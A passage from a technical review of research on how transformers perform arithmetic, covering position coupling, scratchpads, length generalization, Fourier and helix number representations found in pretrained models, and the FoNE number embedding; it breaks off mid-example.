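The other head finds the carry. It compares the tokens' own codes, so it matches the tokens with ID 7, which are the input digits 5 and 4 and the answer digit 0. For input digits a and b, the answer digit c is a + b, plus 1 if a carry came in, and minus 10 if the column produced a carry. So a + b − c is 0 or −1 if the column produced no carry, and 10 or 9 if it did. Here 5 + 4 − 0 = 9, so the tens column carried a 1.

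Attention computes averages, so the construction recovers the sums used in addition with the help of the marker at the start of the sequence, which has the value zero and which every token attends to. When the first head attends equally to the marker, the 6 and the 0, it gets an average of 2 and multiplies it by 3 to recover the sum, 6.

The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, then adds the column sum, a tenth of a + b − c, and a constant of 0.21. Here that gives 6 + 0.9 + 0.21 = 7.11. The network outputs the digit k for any value between k and k + 0.5, or between k + 10 and k + 10.5, so the output is 7. For the units digit, the calculation is 12 + 0 + 0.21 = 12.21, which gives 2. The gaps between these ranges absorb small errors in attention.

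The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To see what training finds, Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer, two-head model on sums of up to 5 digits and averaged its attention over 10,000 sums of 6-digit numbers. The attention pattern closely matched the construction. For each answer digit, one head attended to the two input digits of the next column, and the other attended to the three digits needed to detect a carry.

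The match is good evidence that the model collects the right information, but weaker evidence that the rest of the network uses the same formula, because attention patterns show only which tokens a head attends to. The test also went only one digit beyond the training range, so it doesn't show whether the same mechanism holds at 200 digits.

### Why one layer needs positions

Without any position information, a one-layer transformer can't solve addition. Cho and colleagues prove that such a model must predict the same next token for any two inputs that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. For example, 12+30= and 21+30= contain the same tokens, so the model must give both answers the same first digit, but the correct answers, 42 and 51, differ in both digits.

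Without positions, a transformer can't use the order of the digits, because attention computes a weighted sum, and the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Reversing the numbers doesn't help, and neither do index hints, since the model can't tell which hint belongs to which digit. The highest possible exact-match accuracy without positions is 6.2% for 3-digit sums, 1% for 4-digit sums and 0.13% for 5-digit sums.

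This proof covers only one-layer models without position embeddings (NoPE), not deeper NoPE models, which can recover some order. In the experiments, one-layer models with random-start absolute positions were also hard to train, but the proof doesn't explain that result.

### Multiplication, copying and boards

Position coupling also works on tasks where matching tokens is harder. For multiplication by a two-digit number, Cho and colleagues coupled the digits of both inputs and the answer, starting from the units digit. Models trained on problems whose first number had up to 40 digits generalized to first numbers of about 90 digits.

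One-layer models failed at this task even within the training range, while models with two or more layers generalized. A second theorem shows that two layers with ten heads in total are enough even when the first number is exponentially long. Limiting the second number to two digits matters because each answer digit then depends on only two digit products and a carry.

The results were clearest for copying and reversing strings of digits. After training on up to 40 digits, a one-layer model with position coupling was nearly perfect on strings of up to 300. Models with no positional encoding (NoPE) or random-start absolute positions failed as soon as strings exceeded the training length, even with six layers.

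Cho and colleagues also created a two-dimensional task based on Minesweeper. The model is given a board of mines and empty cells and has to replace each empty cell with the number of mines in the eight cells around it. Each cell has one ID for its row and another for its column, and corresponding cells in the question and answer share both. A model trained on boards with sides of 5 to 9 cells stayed above 98% accuracy up to 12 × 12 boards and was nearly 90% accurate at 14 × 14. With NoPE, the model failed even on board sizes it had been trained on.

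For unexplained reasons, the model in the board experiment also performed better when rows and columns shared one table of position vectors. Using separate tables reduced its reach to 10 × 10.

### Adding many numbers and multiplying long ones

One position ID per token isn't enough when the number of operands varies, because the ID may show that a digit belongs in the tens place without showing which number it belongs to. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by combining position coupling with a scratchpad, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer.

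For addition, the scratchpad contains running totals with their digits reversed. The problem 57 + 48 + 96 = 201 becomes 057+048+096=000>750>501>102. Each token has one ID for its place value and another for the number it belongs to.

| Number as written | 057 | 048 | 096 | 000 | 750 | 501 | 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place-value IDs | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
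| Number ID | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To produce 501 (105 reversed), the model has to add 48 to the previous total of 57. Both have number ID 2, so the number IDs identify which numbers to add, and the place-value IDs line up their digits. Each step adds only two numbers, however many the problem contains.

Cho and colleagues trained models on 500,000 problems with 2 to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each and tested them on up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits each. A six-layer model had a median exact-match accuracy of at least 67.8% across the whole test range, and a two-layer model with two heads per layer reached at least 90%. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy on them corresponds to about one error per 10,000 tokens.

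The method needs both the scratchpad and position coupling. No position scheme generalized beyond the training range without a scratchpad. NoPE and FIRE models that used the scratchpad without coupling could barely solve problems with 13 numbers of 12 digits each.

The small model's better result fits the earlier hypothesis about shortcuts. But Cho and colleagues found no consistent relationship between accuracy and the number of layers or heads, and they suspect the differences come from random variation between runs. The clear exception was the model with one layer and two heads, which failed on longer numbers. One layer with four heads succeeded, and Cho and colleagues prove that this is enough for exponentially many numbers of exponential length.

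Multiplication needs a scratchpad for intermediate steps. For 37 × 925, the model first writes the products 37 × 5, 37 × 2 and 37 × 9 with their digits reversed, as 581+470+333. It then adds them one at a time, shifting each product one place further left, and writes the running totals, also reversed, as 58100>52900>52243, ending with the answer, 34,225. Each token needs three position IDs because a digit's place value changes when its product shifts. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, the models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. With the same scratchpad, NoPE and FIRE had some success only up to about 12 × 12 digits.

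Without the scratchpad, the coupled models failed at general multiplication even within the training range. The Abacus models didn't need a scratchpad at trained lengths, but they used looped layers and eight graphics cards, so the difference probably comes more from architecture and computing power than from how the digits are labeled.

### How much of the work the designer does

In all these experiments, a person specified which tokens belong together. This is a serious objection if the aim is to show that transformers can learn addition on their own, since finding the matching digits seems to be the hardest part.

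The model still has to learn to add the digits and detect carries, because the IDs contain no information about either. The results therefore support the narrower claim that a transformer can learn a rule for addition that works far beyond its training lengths when the IDs supply the digit alignment. They help locate the cause of the failure, but they don't show that a model could find the alignment without help.

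Cho and colleagues accept this limit and describe their method as a way to give a transformer the known structure of a task. In their follow-up, they say that they rely heavily on intuition when designing scratchpads and IDs, and they leave tasks with hidden or unknown structure for future work. In practice, each task needs its own numbering, so a language model working on ordinary text would first have to identify which numbers belong to a calculation and which operation it involves.

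Training data can also supply structure. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation by Association* that training on longer examples of a related task can help a model handle longer examples of the target task. This approach needs no special labels, but someone still has to choose a suitable task and provide long examples of it.

Such transfer isn't always reliable. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained models on two tasks together, copying every number and copying only the even ones. With RoPE, the second task mostly made performance worse outside the trained distances. With NoPE and ALiBi, a scheme that favours nearby tokens, it helped in some cases and hurt in others.

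### When position schemes extrapolate

Research from 2026 helps explain why coupling works when simpler schemes fail. One requirement is that training reaches every position vector that a test will use. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) studied this by training one-layer models to copy the token a fixed number of places before the end of a sequence. The training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, RoPE still scored 83%, while learned absolute positions scored around 7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing.

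This happens because the later position vectors are untrained. Stretching or reusing the trained vectors after training didn't help. Singh and colleagues point out that randomizing the position IDs during training removes this particular problem.

Trained vectors aren't sufficient, though, as the random-start baseline showed. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, identify another requirement for a single attention head that chooses tokens purely by relative position. They prove that a rule learned on short sequences works on long ones only if the distance the head must look back settles on a single value for almost all positions, and if the position scheme can single out that value. Attending to the previous token meets the first condition, but copying and reversing a string don't, because the distance depends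 on the string's length.

Position coupling removes this obstacle by measuring distance in coupled position IDs instead of tokens. In a padded sum of two n-digit numbers, the equals sign is n + 2 tokens after the first number's units digit, but their IDs always differ by 1. The two heads in the one-layer construction need only ID differences of 1 and 0, whatever the length of the sum. Coupling also makes the distance constant in copying and reversing, where it was nearly perfect at more than seven times the training length.

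This explanation goes beyond what Han and colleagues prove. They exclude addition because the correct output depends on the digits as well as their positions. Their theorem also assumes relative positions and a single best match, whereas coupled IDs use learned absolute vectors and several tokens share each ID. In 2,625 measurements on trained models, their theory correctly separated the combinations of task and position scheme that generalized from those that didn't, but it predicted no better than existing rules of thumb.

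*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2025) connects addition to relative positions through translation invariance, meaning that the same rule applies after a shift. When adding numbers, the same rule applies to the tens and the thousands columns. This invariance doesn't hold for token positions when the length of the numbers changes, which may be why RoPE does poorly on long sums unless its rotations follow the coupled IDs.

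Nevermann and Gros provide separate evidence that unfamiliar distances alone cause problems. They kept the input at 256 tokens, so no position was new, and changed only the delay before the model had to copy ten earlier tokens. All the models did well at the trained delays of 15 to 25 tokens but got worse outside that range. RoPE did worst and NoPE best, but the ranking depends on the task, since NoPE failed on longer strings in the copying test by Cho and colleagues.

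Singh and colleagues show that in a sequence of L tokens, the target token's share of a head's attention is 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r), where r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target. If r stays the same, this share shrinks as the input grows, even when the head gives the target more weight than any other token. The one-layer construction for addition counters this by sharpening attention for longer inputs. For a sequence of N tokens, setting M to at least ½ ln N + 3 keeps the errors below 0.1.

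A trained model has no such guarantee. When a model trains on 30-digit sums, digits whose IDs differ by more than 31 never appear in the same problem, so training never penalizes it for confusing ID 10 with ID 150. This could explain why training on longer sums helped position coupling work on longer problems, even though the random start had already trained the vectors for the higher IDs.

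## Periodic number features found in pretrained models, and what happens when they are transplanted

Abacus embeddings and position coupling were designed to fix a known problem, the misalignment of digits in long sums, whereas the idea of encoding a number's value on circles came from studying pretrained language models. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found strong periodic patterns in these models' number embeddings. When they moved the embeddings into an untrained model, it learned to add far more accurately. Their work inspired FoNE.

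Most numbers in this research are short enough to fit in one token, so digit alignment is not an issue. The question is how a network adds two numbers when each is represented by a single vector.

Correlational evidence, such as a spectrum or a probe, can show that a pattern is present in a model's vectors, but the model may not use that pattern. For causal evidence, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the model's answers change.

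### Peaks at 2, 2.5, 5 and 10

Zhou, Fu and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Its tokenizer has a single token for every whole number up to 520, so the team used addition problems with two numbers of up to 260 each. They phrased each problem in one of five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93." After further training on 27,400 problems, the model got 99.74% of the test problems right. The test used new pairs of numbers from the same range, so it didn't measure length generalization.

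To look for periodic patterns, the team put the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 into a table, with one row per number and one column per embedding dimension. Each column is a sequence of 521 values, which a discrete Fourier transform splits into waves, where wave number k has a period of 520/k. For each period, the team combined the wave's strengths across all columns by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Random vectors would give a roughly flat spectrum. The spectrum for GPT-2-XL had clear peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the spectra for other pretrained models looked similar.

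A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and one with period 10 repeats with the last digit. A wave with period 2.5 completes two turns every five numbers, so at whole numbers it depends only on the remainder after division by 5. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. The embeddings have peaks at four of these five periods, and the missing one appeared when the team trained GPT-2-XL on multiplication and analysed the outputs of its layers. The peaks therefore appear to encode the last digit.

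This evidence is correlational. A peak doesn't even guarantee that the residues are easy to read from the embeddings, as *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows.

### Rough size and last digit

To find out how the model uses these patterns, Zhou, Fu and colleagues examined each layer's contribution to the answer. Attention and the feed-forward network (MLP) each add an output to the token's vector. Multiplying either output by the model's output embeddings shows how much it raises or lowers the score (logit) of every possible answer.

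For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the strongest periodic components of the attention output in layer 40 had periods 5 and 10. Many layers also raised the scores of numbers close to the correct answer, 108. Answers read out between layers 20 and 30 were seldom exact but often within 10 of the right one, so the model seems to estimate the sum and then refine it.

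Slow and fast waves complement each other. A wave with period 520 can give higher scores to numbers around 108, but it scores 107 and 108 almost the same. A wave with period 2 clearly separates 107 from 108, but it gives 8 and 408 the same score as 108. In this example, adding the five strongest waves was enough to produce a peak at 108.

The causal test filtered waves out of the layers' outputs while the model ran. Waves with periods above 10.4 were classed as slow, and the rest as fast. Without filtering, accuracy was 99.74%.

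| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Fast | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The model can do without slow waves in attention and almost do without fast waves in the MLPs. Removing slow waves from the MLPs caused errors such as 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct, while removing fast waves from attention caused errors of less than 6. Zhou, Fu and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines remainders such as the last digit.

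The split between attention and the MLPs isn't complete, though. Removing fast waves from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two points, but removing them from the MLPs after they have been removed from attention lowers it by another 51. The MLPs must therefore carry residue information that the model can use when attention doesn't supply it. The filter shows only which information passes through attention, not where the model computed it, so an attention head could be copying a residue that an earlier MLP computed.

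The team found similar periods in the layer outputs of GPT-J and Phi-2, which they gave four worked examples instead of extra training. When the models answered incorrectly, the error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This error pattern is only weak evidence for Fourier features, because any method that gets the last digit right and another digit wrong also produces errors that are multiples of 10.

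### The transplant

Zhou, Fu and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same addition problems from random starting weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy, even though it went through the data 500 times, compared with 50 for the pretrained model. Neither its embeddings nor its layer outputs had the fast periodic peaks. All its answers were within 2 of the correct one, so it had learned to estimate sums closely without working out their last digit separately.

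The transplant experiment compared two versions of GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. One started with random weights throughout. The other started with the pretrained model's token embeddings, which stayed frozen during training, and random weights everywhere else. Both trained on the same addition problems.

The version with pretrained embeddings learned much faster and reached a test accuracy of 100%, compared with 53.95% for the version without them. The team repeated the comparison with five random seeds and got the same outcome each time. This makes the result more reliable than the length generalization results of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, which depended heavily on the seed.

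Like Abacus embeddings, the transplanted embeddings are an engineered input. The transplant is strong causal evidence that the embeddings matter, because the other layers had no pretraining. It is weaker evidence that their periodicity matters, because the embeddings contain several other features that could help.

One is information about size. When Zhou, Fu and colleagues grouped GPT-2's number embeddings by similarity, the groups reflected both the size of a number and whether it was a multiple of 10. A network that receives these vectors doesn't need addition problems to learn that 107 is close to 108.

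The transplant also covered the whole vocabulary, so the model received pretrained vectors for words such as "sum" and "together". This probably helped little, because the model had only five phrasings to learn. The effect on the output layer may matter more. Standard GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to score possible answers, so unless the team separated the two, the transplant also gave the model pretrained vectors for scoring its answers.

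The scale of the embeddings can have a large effect too. Kim, Balasubramanian and Kang (2024), in *On Initializing Transformers with Pre-trained Embeddings*, put embeddings from several pretrained models into new transformers and trained them on language tasks. In one translation test, embeddings from a multilingual version of Google's T5 scored 15.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while randomly initialized embeddings scored 32.4. The T5 values were spread too widely, and after rescaling, the T5 embeddings scored 32.9.

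Another difference is that only the model with pretrained embeddings had a frozen input layer. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) trained language models with frozen random embeddings and found that they still learned, but considerably more slowly. Freezing alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the transplant sped up learning, although that experiment used ordinary text rather than addition.

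Filtering the peaks out of the pretrained embeddings before transplanting them would also have helped to isolate periodicity. So would shuffling the vectors among the numbers, which keeps their scale but destroys all order along the number line. Zhou, Fu and colleagues report neither control. Kim and colleagues used shuffling in their language tests. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, embeddings from Google's BERT raised accuracy from 60.9% to 66.3%, and shuffling them reduced it to 61.0%. But rescaling them without shuffling also removed the gain, so the effects of content and scale can be hard to separate.

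Periodicity still plausibly explains much of the improvement, because the large model trained from scratch had no fast peaks and made only small errors. But that model also reached 94% without those peaks.

### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how pretrained models might combine the periodic features of two numbers to add them. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without further training. The models added numbers from 0 to 99 and got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

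The pair noticed that the vectors for these numbers also vary along a nearly straight line, with larger numbers further along. A point that moves steadily along a line while going round a circle traces a helix. They therefore modelled the vector for a number a as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets contain nine values, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. The matrix C, fitted to the model's own vectors, maps these values into the much larger space of those vectors.

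They chose the periods partly by inspecting a spectrum, which can be misleading because its peaks can depend on an arbitrary choice of how many numbers to analyse. The peak at period 2 appeared with 360 numbers but vanished with 361, because a list of 361 values has no Fourier component with a period of exactly 2. They kept that period because later causal tests supported it.

The main test was activation patching, which means replacing a vector inside a running model with one from another run. Suppose the model is working on 12 + 9. A researcher replaces its vector for 12 with the one it computed for 47 in 47 + 9, and measures how much the score for 56 rises. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this with the model's real vector, and then with approximations of it. In GPT-J, the real vector raised the score of the right answer by up to 8.34. The helix approximation raised it by 7.21, a standard statistical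 summary with the same number of components by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09.

The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, and it failed when fitted to numbers in random order. Removing the helix from GPT-J's vectors hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector. Together, these tests are strong causal evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition. However, the helix doesn't capture everything the model encodes about numbers. It did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

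For the addition itself, they propose the "Clock" algorithm, which researchers had previously found in small networks trained on modular addition. It adds one number to another by turning each circle forward, as a clock hand moves. In GPT-J, this takes place in three main stages:

- Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token.
- MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for the sum.
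- MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Some of the evidence for these stages is again causal. At the last token, an approximation based only on helix(a + b) restored the right answer well, and at some layers it did better than a summary with three times as many components. About 1% of GPT-J's MLP neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted periodic functions preserved about 75% of the performance with the real inputs.

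The central step, building the helix for the sum, remains unexplained. A network could do this with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which multiplies coordinates of the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect GPT-J does something similar, but they couldn't isolate the computation. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama less well than the other two models. They think Llama uses modified or additional methods, possibly because its MLPs have a different design.

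Their account differs from that of Zhou, Fu and colleagues on the role of attention. In GPT-J, attention mostly moves information and MLPs do the arithmetic, whereas in the filtering experiment on GPT-2-XL, attention seemed to compute the residues. This may be because the models differ and one had extra training on addition. But attention could also have been copying the residues in the filtering experiment, since some late attention heads in GPT-J copy the helix for the sum from earlier MLPs to the output.

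A further test by Kantamneni and Tegmark suggests why a model would use circles when it already has a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Small position errors are enough to confuse neighbouring numbers on a line, but they matter much less on a circle with only ten positions.

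### Circles for individual digits

A model could also store each digit separately. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the mistakes Llama 3 8B made when adding between four and eight numbers. About 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. When the correct answer was 833, a mistake such as 633 or 823 was more likely than 831 or 834. A model that stored numbers only as positions on a line should make more small errors like 831 and 834.

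They then trained probes on the vectors of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for numbers up to 2,000. Each probe predicted one digit of the number as a position on a circle with ten positions. On numbers left out of the training, the probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. The results were similar even though Llama has a single token for every number up to 999 and Mistral splits numbers into digits.

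When Levy and Geva wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%. A probe trained to place the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring positions on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the model could encode a number's approximate size and still fail this test.

The probes only show correlation, so Levy and Geva also changed the digits inside the model. They gave Llama problems such as 375 + 0 and, at layer 3, moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10% of the time for the tens digit and 15% for the other two, compared with 0.1% for a number chosen at random. In about half of all cases its answer was close, for example with the changed digit off by one. The digit circles do affect the answer,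 but the low success rate suggests that the model also stores the number in other ways, or has already passed some information on before layer 3.

Digit circles and the helix overlap. The circle for the units digit is the same as the helix's period-10 circle. The circle for the tens digit is a stepped version of the period-100 circle. It puts all numbers from 40 to 49 at 0.4 of a turn, while the helix moves gradually from 0.40 to 0.49. A probe for tens digits could therefore get much of its accuracy from a smooth circle, so its success doesn't show which of the two a model uses.

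### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) doubt that language models use a single procedure for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and concluded that the models combine many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

They first used patching to find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to get most answers right. They then recorded which problems activated each neuron. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the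 score of 158, and together they make it the highest.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. These matches are correlational, so the team also tested them by switching neurons off. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule from 95% by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on other problems. The loss was only partial because each problem involves several rules. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from unrelated rules.

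More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, although the team had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less, either because they failed to respond when they should have or because their effect on its score was too weak. The rules appeared early in the training of Pythia-6.9B and developed gradually, and the team found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

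Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism, but the same neuron can fit both their description and the Fourier one. A neuron that responds to even numbers has a period of 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 gives a rough estimate, as slow waves do. The disagreement is over whether the neurons' contributions amount to one coordinated calculation. The knockouts don't settle this, because switching off the right neurons would damage a Clock algorithm as well. The periodic functions that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons don't settle it either, because they failed to reproduce about a quarter of the performance.

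Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that people chose the categories of rules, so another set might describe the neurons equally well. They also note that models with one token per digit might work differently. Most of the models in the Abacus and position coupling experiments use one token per digit, so these findings provide little evidence about how those models add.

### Base-10 addition for months and hours

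A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that look like separate rules but work together on Fourier features. The study asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle of twelve months, as one would expect from earlier research showing that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles.

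The team located the calculation by learning which directions in the model's vectors carry each piece of information. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month for another almost always changed the answer to match. After that MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 points, and the vectors contained the result instead. The same thing happened with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

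Exchanging results between tasks gave more direct evidence. When the team inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Exchanges in the other direction also worked. At this stage, the model represented 9 and 21 differently, although both correspond to September. It often answered questions like "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but when the team inserted the results from those questions into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of attempts. The model had therefore often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

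Using probes trained only on ordinary addition, the team found circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Using these circles to set a new sum also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours as expected. This is good causal evidence that the tasks share Fourier features, but the team had to make the changes ten times stronger than the model's own signal, possibly because other information in the vectors would otherwise have outweighed them.

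Addition in layer 18 depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons instead left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each with its own period, and each group writes to the circle with that period.

These groups help reconcile the heuristics with the clock. In the questions about hours, one period-5 neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. On its own, this neuron looks like one of the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues describe. But each neuron in a group adds an arrow on the same circle, and the sum of these arrows points to the answer's remainder when divided by the group's period. For "four hours after 18:00", every group points to the correct position for 22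 on its circle.

The neurons' design is also relevant to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't explain. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values computed from its input. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value from the starting point and the other from the amount to add. The trigonometric identity requires products of this kind, although Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons compute it. In ordinary addition, both values depend on both numbers, so the mechanism is less clear.

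Llama's vectors for the starting month do form a circle. At the position where the model produces its answer, however, Feucht and colleagues could reliably find circular arrangements only from about layer 22, well after the addition. A researcher who saw only the geometry could easily have concluded that the model adds months by moving around that circle. The team cautions that the results cover one model and only questions that count forwards, and they didn't investigate how Llama converts 14 into February.

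## FoNE, which encodes a whole number as points on circles

The periodic features in pretrained models cover only numbers short enough for a single token, and tokenizers split longer numbers into pieces. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) introduced Fourier Number Embedding (FoNE), which computes points on circles directly from a number's value, so the model can take in and output a six-digit number as a single token. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the 2024 study that found periodic peaks in GPT-2-XL. For FoNE, the team built the periodic pattern in by hand and trained small transformers from random weights.

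### One circle for each digit

FoNE represents a number by one cosine-sine pair for each digit. The designer first chooses m, the largest number of digits before the decimal point, and n, the largest number after it. Both stay fixed for the whole model. If φ(x, T) is the cosine-sine pair for x with period T, the code for x is

FoNE(x) = [φ(x, 10^(−n+1)), φ(x, 10^(−n+2)), …, φ(x, 10^m)]

which contains 2(m + n) values. Zhou and colleagues use the example 4.17, with one digit before the point and two after it.

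| Period | Remainder of 4.17 | Share of a turn | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 4.17 | 0.417 | −0.87 | 0.50 |

Neighbouring numbers are hard to tell apart on the circle with the longest period, as with 47 and 48 earlier. The numbers 4.17 and 4.18 are a thousandth of a turn apart at period 10, but a tenth of a turn apart at period 0.1. The models store their weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only about three significant digits, so very small differences in angle can disappear. The circles with short periods make these differences larger, which keeps the last digits readable.

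Zhou and colleagues use 41.7 as the example on their project page. With periods 1, 10 and 100, it produces exactly the same six values as the earlier example. The model can still tell the two numbers apart, because m and n are fixed and each pair of entries always has the same period. Moving the decimal point one place to the right shifts the values by one pair of entries.

A model's vectors have hundreds of entries, so FoNE must widen its shorter code to fit. The simplest way is to fill the remaining entries with zeros. A learned matrix can instead turn the code into a full-width vector. Both methods scored 100% on addition and subtraction. On multiplication, the learned matrix scored 99.95% and filling with zeros scored 99.91%. The model then adds the widened code to the embedding of a special token that stands for any number, and to a position embedding if its architecture has one.

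The original transformer marked token positions with the same kind of sine and cosine values. But their periods don't match the decimal digits, so they would be a poor code for reading a number digit by digit.

### Reading the digits back

When every number is its own token, scoring the whole vocabulary isn't feasible, because there are already a million whole numbers with up to six digits. FoNE therefore has a number head, a separate output step that treats the model's last hidden state as pairs of entries, one pair per digit.

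For each pair, the head computes a dot product with each of ten fixed points, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 of a turn. The point with the highest dot product gives the digit. The head predicts all the digits in a single step. During training, the ten dot products are the scores for the ten possible digits, and the loss is the usual classification loss averaged over all the digits.

The dot product of a pair with a fixed point is the pair's length times the cosine of the angle between them. The pair's direction therefore selects the digit, and its length sets the model's confidence. Neighbouring digits are only 36 degrees apart, so a pair of length 1 that points exactly at the right digit gives that digit a probability of about 21%. The length has to be about 28 for the probability to reach 99%.

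Zhou and colleagues chose classification over regression, which would have the model predict the value itself. Regression can produce 1996.9999 for the year 1997. The numerical error is tiny, but the result is useless in a sentence.

### Why normalization does little harm

Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to keep the values in a stable range. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. This is a problem for any encoding that stores information in the size of its entries. If 888 is encoded as (8, 8, 8) and 999 as (9, 9, 9), the two vectors point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical. xVal, an earlier method that multiplies a single learned vector by the number's value, has a similar weakness.

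FoNE stores each residue in the ratio between the two entries of a pair, so dividing both entries by the same amount preserves the residue. All FoNE codes have the same length because every cosine-sine pair has length 1. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), which proposes a competing code, treats constant length as one of its requirements for a good number embedding and finds that FoNE meets it.

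Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries. Zhou and colleagues prove that this is also harmless, but they assume the average is already zero, which isn't true of every number. The number 0, for example, sits at (1, 0) on every circle, so the average of its entries is positive. This gap in the proof seems to matter little in practice, since a model based on GPT-2 Large gave the same results on decimal addition as the Llama-based one.

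### Adding numbers adds angles

Fourier codes suit addition because adding two numbers adds their angles, on every circle at once. The cosine identity given earlier for the Clock algorithm has a counterpart for the sine,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

so the pair for the sum depends only on the two input pairs with the same period. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* describes this as turning addition into a simple, local operation. No circle needs a carry from another, because the period-100 circle already includes the units.

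The network still has to learn this operation. The formulas multiply coordinates, whereas attention only computes weighted sums. On the period-10 circle, the average of the points for 7 and 8 lies at 0.75 of a turn, which is half the angle required. The points for 2 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The feed-forward layers therefore have to do much of the computation. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026), which looks for embeddings that support arithmetic directly, notes that FoNE is not designed for this and leaves the operation to the language model.

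Even perfect addition of angles doesn't always give the right digits. The sum 47 + 38 = 85, an illustration that doesn't come from the paper, shows why:

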